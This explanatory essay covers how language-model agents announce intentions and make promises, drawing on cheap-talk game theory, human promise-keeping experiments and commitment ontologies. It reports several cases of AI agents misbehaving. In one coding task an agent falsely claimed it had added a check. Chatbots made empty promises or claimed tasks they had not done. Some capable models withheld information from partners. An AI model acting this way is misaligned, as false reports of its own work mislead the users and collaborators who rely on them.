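# Communication and Commitment Between Language-Model Agents

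## Language-model agents, their messages and the games that test them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that reads and produces text, chooses actions as well as words. The software developer Willison (2025) gives a widely used definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the model can request, such as reading a file, running a command, placing an order or sending a message. At each turn of the loop, the model receives a prompt containing its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and writes an output. If the output contains a tool request, the ordinary software around the model (the harness) carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or a step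 limit.

Developers now have several such agents work on the same job. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code describes teams of agents that share a task list, claim tasks from it and message one another directly. Some of these messages are announcements, which state what the sender intends to do, whether or not anything holds the sender to it. Researchers study announcements in real tasks, mostly programming, and in small games whose rules set exactly what an agent gains or loses by breaking its word.

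### How a message reaches another agent

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks, built from open-source software, in which two agents divide a change to a program. In one task, an agent changes how a program stores images so that they become editable, while its partner adds a backup function to the same piece of code. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and sees only its own assignment. It has tools for files and the terminal, and a tool for sending free text to its partner. At the end, a script merges the two sets of edits and runs the tests for both features. The agents therefore have to settle who edits what, and they can do so only by sending messages.

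A message in this set-up goes into a database, and the harness puts it into the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. It appears there as text alongside the assignment, the contents of files and the partner's own earlier output. The partner cannot look at the sender's copy of the program to check the message.

Experiments with games use the same route, but with much shorter messages. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the rules of a game, a line with the action it had publicly announced, and a line with how many other players had announced a given action. The experimenters chose all the announcements, including the model's own, so that every model would face the same situations. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), each agent instead wrote its own one-sentence message before acting.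 The harness held back the first message until the second was ready, so neither agent could adapt its message to the other's.

### Why words and actions can differ

The same model writes the message and the command that edits a file, but as separate outputs, often many steps apart. The harness adds the message to the partner's prompt and sends the command to the machine. Unless a developer adds a check, no part of the loop compares the two. The earlier message usually stays in the sender's own prompt, where it can influence what the model writes next, but this does not guarantee that the command will match the message.

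In one of the programming tasks, for example, an agent wrote to its partner, "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104", and later reported the work as complete, with a checkmark. After the merge, the check was missing. The partner had relied on the claim and had no access to the other agent's copy, so it could not have found out in time. The agents in these experiments ran on 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may make this error less often, but it can still happen in any system that sends words and commands separately.

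*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler case, in which a chatbot promises a person a reminder. If the chatbot has a reminder tool, "I'll remind you at 9 am" comes true only when the model also calls that tool. Without such a tool, the model can still write the sentence, but no reminder will come, because the model does not run again until the user does something. When the models had no tools and the prompt did not describe their limits, a group of four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) promised something they could not do, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of replies. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though this figure should be treated with some caution because the same model also judged the replies. Where a suitable tool did exist, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, still made some promises without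 calling it.

### Payoffs, dominant actions and equilibria

In programming tasks, it is hard to tell why an agent did something other than what it announced. It may have lost track, found a better plan, or lacked the skill. Games remove much of this doubt because they allow few actions and the consequences are explicit.

In game theory, a game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers, and players prefer higher ones. In the three games below, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, and everyone knows all the payoffs. A language model receives the payoffs as text in its prompt. The prompts of Shi and colleagues, for example, state the rules and end with an instruction to maximise the final payout. Game theory predicts what a player who follows that instruction perfectly would do,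 but it takes experiments to find out what a given model does.

The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

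Take the position of one player. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 3 instead of 2. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant action. In symbols, action $a$ strictly dominates action $a'$ for player $i$ if

$$u_i(a, a_{-i}) > u_i(a', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } a_{-i},$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. A player with a dominant action need not guess what the others will do.

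Many games have no dominant action. Researchers usually analyze these games by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation gives both players more, but it is not an equilibrium because either player can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. A game is a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

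The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In the version that Lorè and colleagues used, two players who both hunt the stag get 5 each, and two who both hunt the hare get 1 each. If one hunts the hare while the other hunts the stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Only one payoff differs from those in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

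| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (A) | 2 each | 5 each |
| One defects (B), the other cooperates (A) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both defect (B) | 1 each | 1 each |

With that payoff, the best reply to A is now A, which yields 5 instead of 3, and the best reply to B is B, which yields 1 instead of 0. Neither action is dominant, and both matching outcomes, A with A and B with B, are Nash equilibria. The Stag Hunt is therefore a coordination game, in which players gain by matching and more than one match is stable. The difficulty is that each player is unsure what the other will choose. If $p$ is the probability that the other player chooses A, then A yields $5p$ on average and B yields $3p + (1 - p)$, so A is the better choice when $p$ is above one third.

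### Five diners and one bill

In the Diner's Dilemma, a group social dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally. Each orders either an expensive dish, which gives joy worth 10 and costs 8, or a cheap one, which gives joy worth 5 and costs 2. A diner's payoff is the joy from their own dish minus one fifth of the total bill.

If all five diners order the cheap dish, the bill is 10, each pays 2, and each has a payoff of $5 - 2 = 3$. If all five order the expensive dish, the bill is 40, each pays 8, and each has a payoff of $10 - 8 = 2$, so everyone is worse off. If one diner orders the expensive dish and the other four order the cheap one, the bill is $8 + 4 \times 2 = 16$ and each pays 3.2. The diner with the expensive dish then gets $10 - 3.2 = 6.8$, and the others get $5 - 3.2 = 1.8$ each.

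Switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one adds 5 to a diner's joy and 6 to the bill, of which the diner pays a fifth, or 1.2. The diner therefore gains $5 - 1.2 = 3.8$ whatever the others order.

| Other diners who order expensive | Payoff from cheap | Payoff from expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 2.0 |

Ordering the expensive dish is therefore dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to order it. The other four diners bear the remaining 4.8 of the extra cost, so each switch lowers the group's total payoff by 1 point. Someone eating alone would order the cheap dish, for a payoff of 3 rather than 2, so splitting the bill creates the dilemma. A larger table makes it worse, because the gain from switching with $n$ diners is $5 - 6/n$, which rises with $n$.

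This theory describes capable language models rather well in social dilemmas without communication. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other dilemmas, each played once, and the more recent models nearly always defected. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Small models can depart much further from the theory. Lorè and colleagues included a game called Harmony, in which one action is dominant and is also best for both players. Pairs of agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B, playing ten rounds without messages, nevertheless alternated between the two actions in 591 of 600 cases. When a model like that announces one action and plays another, the reason may have nothing to do with temptation.

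### Cheap talk and binding commitment

In a variant of the game, the players exchange announcements before they choose. These announcements are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and do not change the payoffs, including the sender's. A diner who announces the cheap dish still gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive one instead.

A binding commitment is an obligation that a rule, a payment or a program enforces, so that breaking it is impossible or leaves the agent worse off. Once the diners accept a penalty of 4 for anyone who promises the cheap dish and orders the expensive one, a diner who breaks that promise ends up 0.2 worse off than by keeping it.

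Tewolde and colleagues tested two binding arrangements. These were contracts, which transfer points between players depending on what they do, and mediators, third parties that players can let choose for them and whose plan everyone can read in advance. The messages in the games of Shi and of Lorè are cheap talk in the strict sense. Messages between programming agents are close to cheap talk, since nothing enforces them, but they use up steps that an agent could otherwise use on its task. An agent has at most 100 steps, and some of the agents that Khatua and colleagues tested used as much as a fifth of their steps on communication.

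The three games give an agent different incentives to keep its word. Suppose everyone has announced the cooperative action and the others will keep to it. Breaking the announcement raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 3 to 6.8 in the dinner game. In the Stag Hunt it lowers the payoff from 5 to 3, which is one reason a message that doesn't itself change the payoffs can be more credible there.

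In the Stag Hunt, an announcement of A changes the listener's best action if it raises $p$ from below one third to above it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Diner's Dilemma, a listener that cares only about its own payoff does best to defect whether or not it believes the announcement, so its defection isn't evidence that it disbelieved the announcement.

Whether the speaker keeps its word is therefore a separate question from whether the listener acts on it. The missing bypass check was a failure by the speaker. Khatua and colleagues also describe a failure by the listener. One agent told its partner exactly where it would insert a new block of code, and the partner, with that message in its prompt, carried on as though the block would never exist. The merge failed, and more reliable promises from the speaker would not have prevented this.

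## When a costless announcement deserves belief

An agent that cannot check an announcement can still consider the sender's interests. If the sender would lose by misleading it, the agent has a reason to believe the message, even though the sender gave up nothing to send it. Economists worked out this idea first for messages about facts only the sender knows, then for messages about what the sender intends to do.

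### Messages about facts

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco considers both equally likely. If Sally and Rayco both do better when her job matches her ability, she can tell Rayco her ability and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would get her a job she doesn't want.

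Now suppose that the demanding job pays more, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Making the claim has no direct effect on Sally's payoff in either version, and it is uninformative here only because her interests have changed.

In most situations, the sender's and receiver's interests overlap only partly. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*, with a sender who is better informed than the receiver. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the model, Sally's ability is a number $t$, and Rayco sets her pay and workload according to its estimate of $t$. Sally would like a somewhat higher salary, but not a job she can't handle, so she would most like Rayco to believe that her ability is $t + b$. Both of them know $b$, which measures how far their interests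 diverge.

Sally cannot credibly state her exact ability here. If Rayco subtracts some amount from her claim, she can add the same amount beforehand. Vague statements can still be credible, because her only way to exaggerate may be to overstate her ability by more than she wants.

A simple case shows how. Let ability lie between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let Sally choose between two messages, "low" and "high". Suppose that she says "low" whenever her ability is below some cut-off $x$. Rayco's best estimate is then $x/2$ after "low" and $(1+x)/2$ after "high". For the cut-off to be stable, an applicant exactly at $x$ must find both messages equally good, so her preferred estimate, $x + b$, must lie halfway between Rayco's two estimates:

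$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.3, and Rayco estimates 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An applicant with ability 0.2 wants Rayco to estimate 0.3. Saying "high" would make the estimate 0.35 too high, while saying "low" makes it only 0.15 too low, so she truthfully says "low". The cut-off falls as $b$ grows. At $b = 0.25$ it reaches zero, and even these two messages no longer tell Rayco anything about ability.

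Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always have this form under standard assumptions: the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired an error in the proof, but the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, in a certain sense, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided the players settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. They thus replaced the question of whether to believe a costless message with the question of how much it can convey.

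### The equilibrium in which nobody listens

Even when interests coincide completely, there is an equilibrium in which messages have no effect. If Rayco ignores Sally, she has no reason to choose her words with care and may as well babble, and if she babbles, Rayco is right to ignore her. Rayco would then give every applicant the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Farrell and Rabin point out that every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling" equilibrium.

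Many other equilibria work equally well with different words. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco knew the code. Game theory can therefore show that a message *could* inform the listener, but this alone doesn't establish that it will, or which words will do it.

Farrell and Rabin fill this gap by observing that people who share a language with the speaker start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, it would be absurd to ignore Sally when she has no reason to lie. That seems right for people, but it is an assumption based largely on introspection, and it needs testing for other kinds of listener.

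### Two tests for an announced intention

Only the sender knows their plan, just as only Sally knows her ability. But unlike her ability, which is already fixed when she speaks, a plan can change after it is announced, sometimes because the listener believed the announcement. Economists therefore apply two tests.

An announcement is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it and responds as well as they can, the speaker does best by carrying it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

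Two people want to meet and don't care whether they do so at the station or the café. One of them announces, "I will be at the station." If the other believes this and goes there, the speaker does best by going too, so the announcement is self-committing. A speaker who actually planned to go to the café would not want the other person at the station, so the announcement is also self-signalling, and the listener has good reason to believe it.

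In the Stag Hunt, "I will play A" (hunt the stag) passes only one of the tests. It is self-committing, because if the listener believes it and plays A, the speaker gets 5 by playing A and only 3 by playing B. It isn't self-signalling, because a speaker who means to play B also wants to be believed, since they get 3 if the listener plays A and only 1 if the listener plays B.

A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both. Defection is dominant, so the speaker does best to break the promise whatever the listener does. A speaker who plans to defect also gets a higher payoff if the listener cooperates (3) than if the listener defects (1), and so has as much reason to make the promise as a speaker who plans to keep it.

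| Game | Speaker's payoff if the listener plays A: keep / break | Self-committing? | Payoff to a speaker who means to play B: listener plays A / plays B | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting (A = station) | 1 / 0 | Yes | 0 / 1 | Yes |
| Stag Hunt (A = stag) | 5 / 3 | Yes | 3 / 1 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (A = cooperate) | 2 / 3 | No | 3 / 1 | No |

### Aumann's objection

The Stag Hunt is the disputed case. The game theorist Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that players in a game of this type learn nothing from an agreement to play the better equilibrium. With the payoffs above, the argument runs as follows:

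1. A speaker who means to play A wants the listener to play A, because that yields 5 instead of 0.
2. A speaker who means to play B also wants the listener to play A, because that yields 3 instead of 1.
3. Saying "I will play A" costs nothing and may persuade the listener, so the speaker says it whatever the plan.
4. A message that the speaker sends under every plan reveals nothing about which plan the speaker has.
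5. The listener should therefore hold the same belief as before and choose the same action as before.

The first two steps follow from the payoffs, and the fourth is simple logic. The weak point is the third, which assumes that the speaker's plan is fixed before the speaker talks. A speaker who expects the message to persuade the listener also expects the listener to play A. The best reply to A is A, and playing B instead would lose the speaker 2 points. On this view, once the speaker has sent the message, a plan to play A is more plausible than a plan to play B.

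This reply is limited because the speaker may doubt that the message will work. A speaker who puts the chance that the listener plays A below one third does better by playing B, but still has reason to say "I will play A" because the message can only help. So the listener should believe the message if, and only if, the speaker expects the listener to believe it. Belief and disbelief are both consistent with the payoffs, so more reasoning about the payoffs doesn't settle the dispute. Aumann's argument is also stronger when the speaker has chosen an action before sending the message, since the plan is then fixed.

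*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, a working paper on Aumann's conjecture, says that Farrell and Rabin agreed with Aumann's logic but suspected that cheap talk would lead players to the efficient outcome anyway. The published version, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), tested the two views with human players, only one of whom could send a message. A later summary in *A stranger in a strange land* (Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) reports that messages of the form "I intend to play A" significantly improved results in coordination games but did little in games whose only equilibrium is a bad one.

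Aumann also has some experimental support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, compared play with and without messages in several two-player coordination games. Without messages, play converged on the worse equilibrium, and messages moved it towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when the payoffs made players strictly prefer one choice by their opponent whatever they themselves did, the condition in steps 1 and 2. These results from human players suggest that Aumann was right about which games make agreements fragile, but went too far in claiming that talk conveys nothing in such games.

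### Promises that people keep although breaking them pays

People also keep promises that fail both tests. Farrell and Rabin remarked that people seem to lie less, and to question one another's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. They cite bargaining experiments from 1995 in which talking let people achieve more than the theoretical maximum for self-interested bargainers with private information. They took this to mean that some people were telling the truth despite incentives to lie.

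*The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) reports an online experiment with 3,003 people in the United States. Five players take turns in a fixed order, and each can take or pass. A player who takes ends the game and gets 10 points times their position, so 10 for the first player and 50 for the fifth, while everyone else gets 5. If all five pass, each gets 30.

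If the players in this game care only about points, the first player should take 10 immediately. The fifth player would take, since taking gives 50 and passing gives 30. The fourth player, expecting that, would take 40 rather than be left with 5, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player.

In one condition, every player except the first had to send the preceding player either "I promise to Pass" or "I promise to Take". Nothing enforced these promises, but 77.6% of the people who promised to pass did so. When sending a message was optional, people kept 80.9% of their promises to pass, and when it cost 5 points, they kept 82.1%. These rates combine players in positions with different incentives. The fifth player always gains by breaking a promise to pass, while the second player does better by passing if all later players also pass.

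The rates also overstate the promise's effect, because some of these people would have passed anyway. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives a better measure. Mandatory promises raised passing from 61% in a control group without messages to 69%, and the chance that all five players would pass from 7.2% to 14.6%. Optional and paid promises had no significant effect on passing, mainly because fewer people made them. Casal and colleagues paid £0.05 per point, so the fifth player gave up only £1 by keeping a promise to pass. People may well behave differently when more is at stake.

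One explanation for this behaviour is guilt. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied games in which the second of two players could send written messages before the first player decided whether to trust them. A second player who chose "Don't Roll" kept 14 and left the other with nothing, while one who chose "Roll" kept 10 and gave the other a five-in-six chance of getting 12. Promises made people more trusting and more trustworthy. Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a promise raises the listener's expectations, and that the speaker keeps it to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing the listener.

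Vanberg (2008) asked whether people keep promises because of the listener's expectations or because they gave their word. These reasons are normally hard to tell apart because the person who expects something is also the person who was promised it. Vanberg separated them by switching partners. Two people chatted and often promised each other to choose "Roll". Some of those who then had to choose got a new partner, who had chatted with someone else. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's chat, but the new partner didn't know about the switch.

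A new partner who had received a promise in that chat therefore expected as much as the original partner would have. Someone who acts from guilt about disappointing a partner's expectations should treat the two alike, while someone who cares about keeping their own word should be more generous to the partner they made the promise to. Vanberg concluded that people's own word mattered more than their partners' expectations.

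It remains unclear whether people keep promises out of guilt or out of moral commitment to their own word. Charness and colleagues repeated the partner switch with people randomly assigned to a red or a blue group. When both people had promised to cooperate, guilt fitted their behaviour better if they were in the same group, and moral commitment fitted it better if they were in different groups. Either motive would change the real payoffs of the game. If breaking a promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma feels as bad as losing more than 1 point, keeping it becomes the better choice, and the promise becomes self-committing even though the payoff table hasn't changed.

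How people communicate matters too. Balliet (2010) found across many social-dilemma experiments that communication increased cooperation on average, most of all when people met face to face. Charness and colleagues mention some other experiments in which free chat helped a good deal, but ticking a box to send a ready-made message in the same games did nothing. Results from conversations between people are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a one-line announcement, even when the players are people rather than language models.

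### Four language models and a single word

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested one-word announcements in a four-agent Stag Hunt. If all four agents hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If even one hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. In the version with communication, each agent first broadcasts a word of its choice, which the prompt describes as non-binding cheap talk. All four then see the words and choose an action.

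The groups consisted of four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The paper describes the game as having three rounds, but the prompt without communication mentions ten. The paper doesn't report how many runs it used for this game. The 30 runs per condition it reports are from a separate experiment on whether playing simpler games first helps agents cooperate.

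Hunting the stag is riskier here than with two players. It is the better choice only if the probability that all three others hunt it is above 30%. If they choose independently, each has to hunt the stag with a probability of about 67%. Without messages, none of the agents in the mixed groups did so.

Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 48.3% for mixed groups with messages, and the abstract of their March 2026 conference version repeats this figure. Their payoffs suggest that the true rate was twice as high. In another set-up with two pairs of models from the same families, they report a cooperation rate of 50.0% with messages, but also that the agents earned 30 points each with no variation, which they describe as perfect coordination. Over three rounds, every player can earn 30 only if all four hunt the stag every time, which is a cooperation rate of 100%. The calculation may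 have counted each round's message as well as its action, which would halve the rate. If the same happened in the mixed groups, their rate with messages was 96.7%.

The agents' choice of words fits Farrell and Rabin's view of language. The agents soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, though any word could have served as the signal. Words such as "together" and "cooperate" worked less well, perhaps because they don't name an action.

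This Stag Hunt also avoids Aumann's objection. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so an agent that plans to hunt a hare gains nothing by persuading the others to hunt the stag. In the two-player version above, the same lie raises the liar's payoff from 1 to 3. The high cooperation rate shows that these models can use a word to coordinate when nobody has a reason to lie, but it doesn't show how they would treat an announcement that might be self-serving.

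The prompts may also have contributed. In the communication phase, the agents read that their goal was to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. The version without messages did not include this sentence. An experiment that kept the instructions but showed the agents random words would separate the effect of the words from that of the instructions.

The same paper shows how different the outcome can be when interests conflict. In its public goods game, four agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and share it equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant action in this stage. Afterwards, agents can punish one another, paying one token for every three that the target loses.

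Costless messages raised the contribution rate in this game from 48% to 71%, even though game theory gives the agents no reason to keep their word. But average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Larger contributions alone would have made the group richer, so punishment must account for the loss. Madmoun and Lahlou write that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

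A check with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview was more encouraging: cooperation rose from 0% to 100%. But the check used a public goods game that multiplied the pot by 4. With four players, each contributed token returns one token to the agent that gave it, so an agent loses nothing by contributing. The check did not test the Stag Hunt or a real conflict of interest.

No one appears to have published a replication of the Stag Hunt experiment on models released in 2026. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) also lets agents talk before they play, but it mainly examines how steady their behaviour is rather than how much they cooperate. Newer models may handle a one-word signal easily, since the older ones mostly did. It is less clear whether shared interests are enough to make them communicate honestly and fully.

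*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight widely used models, gives a reason to doubt announcements even when agents share a goal. Its agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another, so the conflict of interest that Crawford and Sobel call $b$ was zero. OpenAI's o3 nevertheless reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate a lack of skill from a failure to cooperate, and found that several of the capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. These models violated an assumption of economists' tests of credibility, that a speaker with no reason to mislead will be forthcoming.

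## What makes an announcement a commitment

Payoffs can show whether a speaker has a reason to keep its word, but whether it owes anyone anything for breaking it depends on the kind of statement it made. Suppose one programming agent writes to another, "I will update the tests." The sentence could be a prediction, a report of a present intention or a promise, and a promise creates a commitment.

A prediction is right or wrong depending on what happens. An agent can predict its own behaviour much as it would a colleague's, for example by warning that it will probably run out of steps. The warning gives its partner information but doesn't oblige the agent to do anything. A report of intention describes the agent's plan at the time of writing. It is false if the agent has no such plan, but a later change of mind doesn't make it false.

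When an agent promises its partner updated tests, it describes a plan and also gives the partner a claim to those tests. The commitment is the resulting obligation, which remains even if the agent drops its plan or the message disappears from its prompt.

### Persistent goals and obligations to others

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent pursues until it has achieved the goal, knows that the goal is impossible, or no longer has the reason for it. An agent that intends to update the tests will therefore try again after a failed attempt, but will stop if someone deletes the code those tests cover. The definition doesn't involve anyone else, so an agent can have an intention without telling anyone and doesn't need permission to drop a goal when the reason for it is gone.

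Castelfranchi (1995) instead treated commitment as a relation in which one agent has an obligation to another, the creditor. According to Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Castelfranchi also required the creditor to want the promised result, both sides to know this, and the creditor to accept the commitment. Singh kept the relation but dropped these conditions. He argued that a professor who offers a student a research assistantship by letter has a commitment as soon as the letter is in the post, even though the student hasn't read it.

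Singh's and Castelfranchi's accounts differ on when a commitment begins, which matters for agents because a message may wait in a database until the receiver's next step. On Singh's account, the commitment can already exist during that wait, while on Castelfranchi's it begins only after the receiver has read the message and agreed.

### One commitment from start to finish

Singh writes a commitment as $C(x, y, G, p)$, where $x$ is the debtor, $y$ the creditor and $p$ the condition the debtor must bring about. $G$ is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes between the two. For programming agents, $G$ could be the team together with the rules its operator has set. In the later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives more weight to an antecedent, a condition that must hold before the debtor owes anything. The version Tang and colleagues use in *Empty Commitments*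 also includes a time window.

Suppose that agent A writes to agent B, "Once you finish the parser, I will update its tests before tonight's build." The commitment can then develop as follows:

| Stage | In the example | Who or what brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Created, still conditional | A sends the message while B is working on the parser | The debtor |
| In force | B finishes the parser | Whatever makes the antecedent true |
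| Discharged | A updates the tests | Usually the debtor |
| Released | B tells A to leave the tests alone | The creditor or the group |
| Cancelled | A tells B that it will not update them | The debtor, if the group's rules allow it |
| Violated | The build starts with the old tests | The debtor, by failing to act in time |

These stages don't have to occur in a fixed order. For instance, A can discharge the commitment early by updating the tests before B finishes the parser. The commitment can also gain a new debtor through delegation or a new creditor through assignment.

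Whether B releases A or A cancels, the tests stay as they were, but the consequences differ. If B releases A, A owes nothing more. If A cancels, the group's rules determine whether that was acceptable and whether A owes B something else, such as an early warning. Singh considers these rules as important as the conditions for keeping a commitment, because agents that can never cancel are too inflexible and agents that can cancel at will have not committed to anything. The deadline also matters, because without one B could never establish that A had failed, only that A had not acted yet.

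### Why the same words can bind in one place and not in another

A message creates a commitment only if the sender's and receiver's conventions give it that effect. In Singh's example, a stockbroker's price quote to a trader only reports the last known price, but a merchant's quote to a customer can be an offer to sell at that price. The offer might last 30 days in trade between businesses, or one minute on an airline's website.

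Whether an announcement between agents is a commitment depends on the rules they operate under. In the four-agent Stag Hunt of Madmoun and Lahlou, the prompt described the messages as non-binding cheap talk, so an agent that said "stag" and then hunted a hare would have broken its announcement without violating a commitment. Programming agents usually have no rule about whether messages are binding, so it is unclear whether "I will update the tests" is a promise. A developer can remove the doubt, for example by giving promises their own message type.

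Singh also separates commitments to act from commitments to the truth of a claim. An agent that says "I will update the tests" commits to updating them, while one that says "I have updated the tests" commits to the truth of that statement. The agent with the missing bypass check, described earlier, broke both kinds of commitment.

### Promises that were impossible from the start

The philosopher Searle held that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what they promise. Tang and colleagues turned this into a test for chatbots. They call a promise empty if it concerns something after the current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. For example, a chatbot makes an empty promise if it says it will send a reminder later but will not run again.

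An agent makes an empty promise when its tools, its memory, or the lack of any software to start it again already rule out keeping it. An observer can identify an empty promise from a single reply and a description of the deployment. A broken promise is one the agent could have kept, so an observer has to wait and see what the agent does.

A promise can be empty in three ways. The agent may lack the means, as when it promises an email without having an email tool. It may not be running at the promised time. Or it may promise that somebody else will act, for example that a colleague will call back, when it cannot assign that person the task.

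Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on these requests in five set-ups. Each set-up had one version that left the model to infer its situation and another that included a short paragraph of facts about it, such as that the model runs only when the user writes. The table shows the share of replies that contained an empty promise, a false claim to have done the task, or a feasible promise without the tool call it needed.

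| What the agent had | Failures without the facts | Failures with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 25.0% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% | 19.5% |
| These tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| These tools and a memory | 28.8% | 22.6% |
| These tools and tickets to human staff | 23.7% | 15.4% |

Without tools, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. The facts lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rate from 4.4% to 1.7%. They helped little once a scheduler was available, since a model that knows it cannot act between messages must still decide to call the scheduler. With the scheduler, the small models failed to make the necessary call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that required one. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder.

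Stronger measures had drawbacks. Explicit instructions to call the right tool or decline cut failures by 40.6 percentage points when there were no tools. With a scheduler, they cut failures by only 4.4 points and raised the refusal rate for feasible requests by 8.8 points. Tang and colleagues then checked every reply automatically and had the model rewrite those that failed. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where the refusal rate for feasible requests rose by only 0.8 points. A rewritten reply tells the user that no reminder is coming, which is better than a false assurance, but it does not set the reminder they asked for.

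The failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because the checker counted honest refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises more often than human annotators did. Correcting only for such false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the rate without tools at 31.5% or more. Just over half of the requests came from hand-written templates, and the models failed more often on these than on requests from real voice-assistant and customer-support data. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, a rough estimate after human checks was 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, mainly because few users asked for later action. The 45.9% is the rate for small models when users do ask.

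These were promises to people, but agents can make empty promises to one another too. If an agent uses its last permitted step to write "I'll fix the remaining tests later", the harness will never run it again. Its partner may not have this information, but the harness does, and could flag the message before delivering it.

It is less clear whether a promise that an agent cannot keep creates a commitment. One could say that it does not, because nobody can be obligated to do the impossible. Singh's account is more permissive and allows an agent to commit to making the sky green. The debtor then has an obligation that it is certain to violate. This view has a practical advantage, because a user who relied on a promised reminder can still hold the debtor responsible.

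### Who can let an agent off

The other hard case concerns promises that an agent could keep. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that serves a whole team in a company chat. In one episode, Alice asks it to book a meeting room called Maple once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Later, someone says the room is no longer needed. After some unrelated messages, another program announces that the agenda is final, and the assistant must decide whether to book the room.

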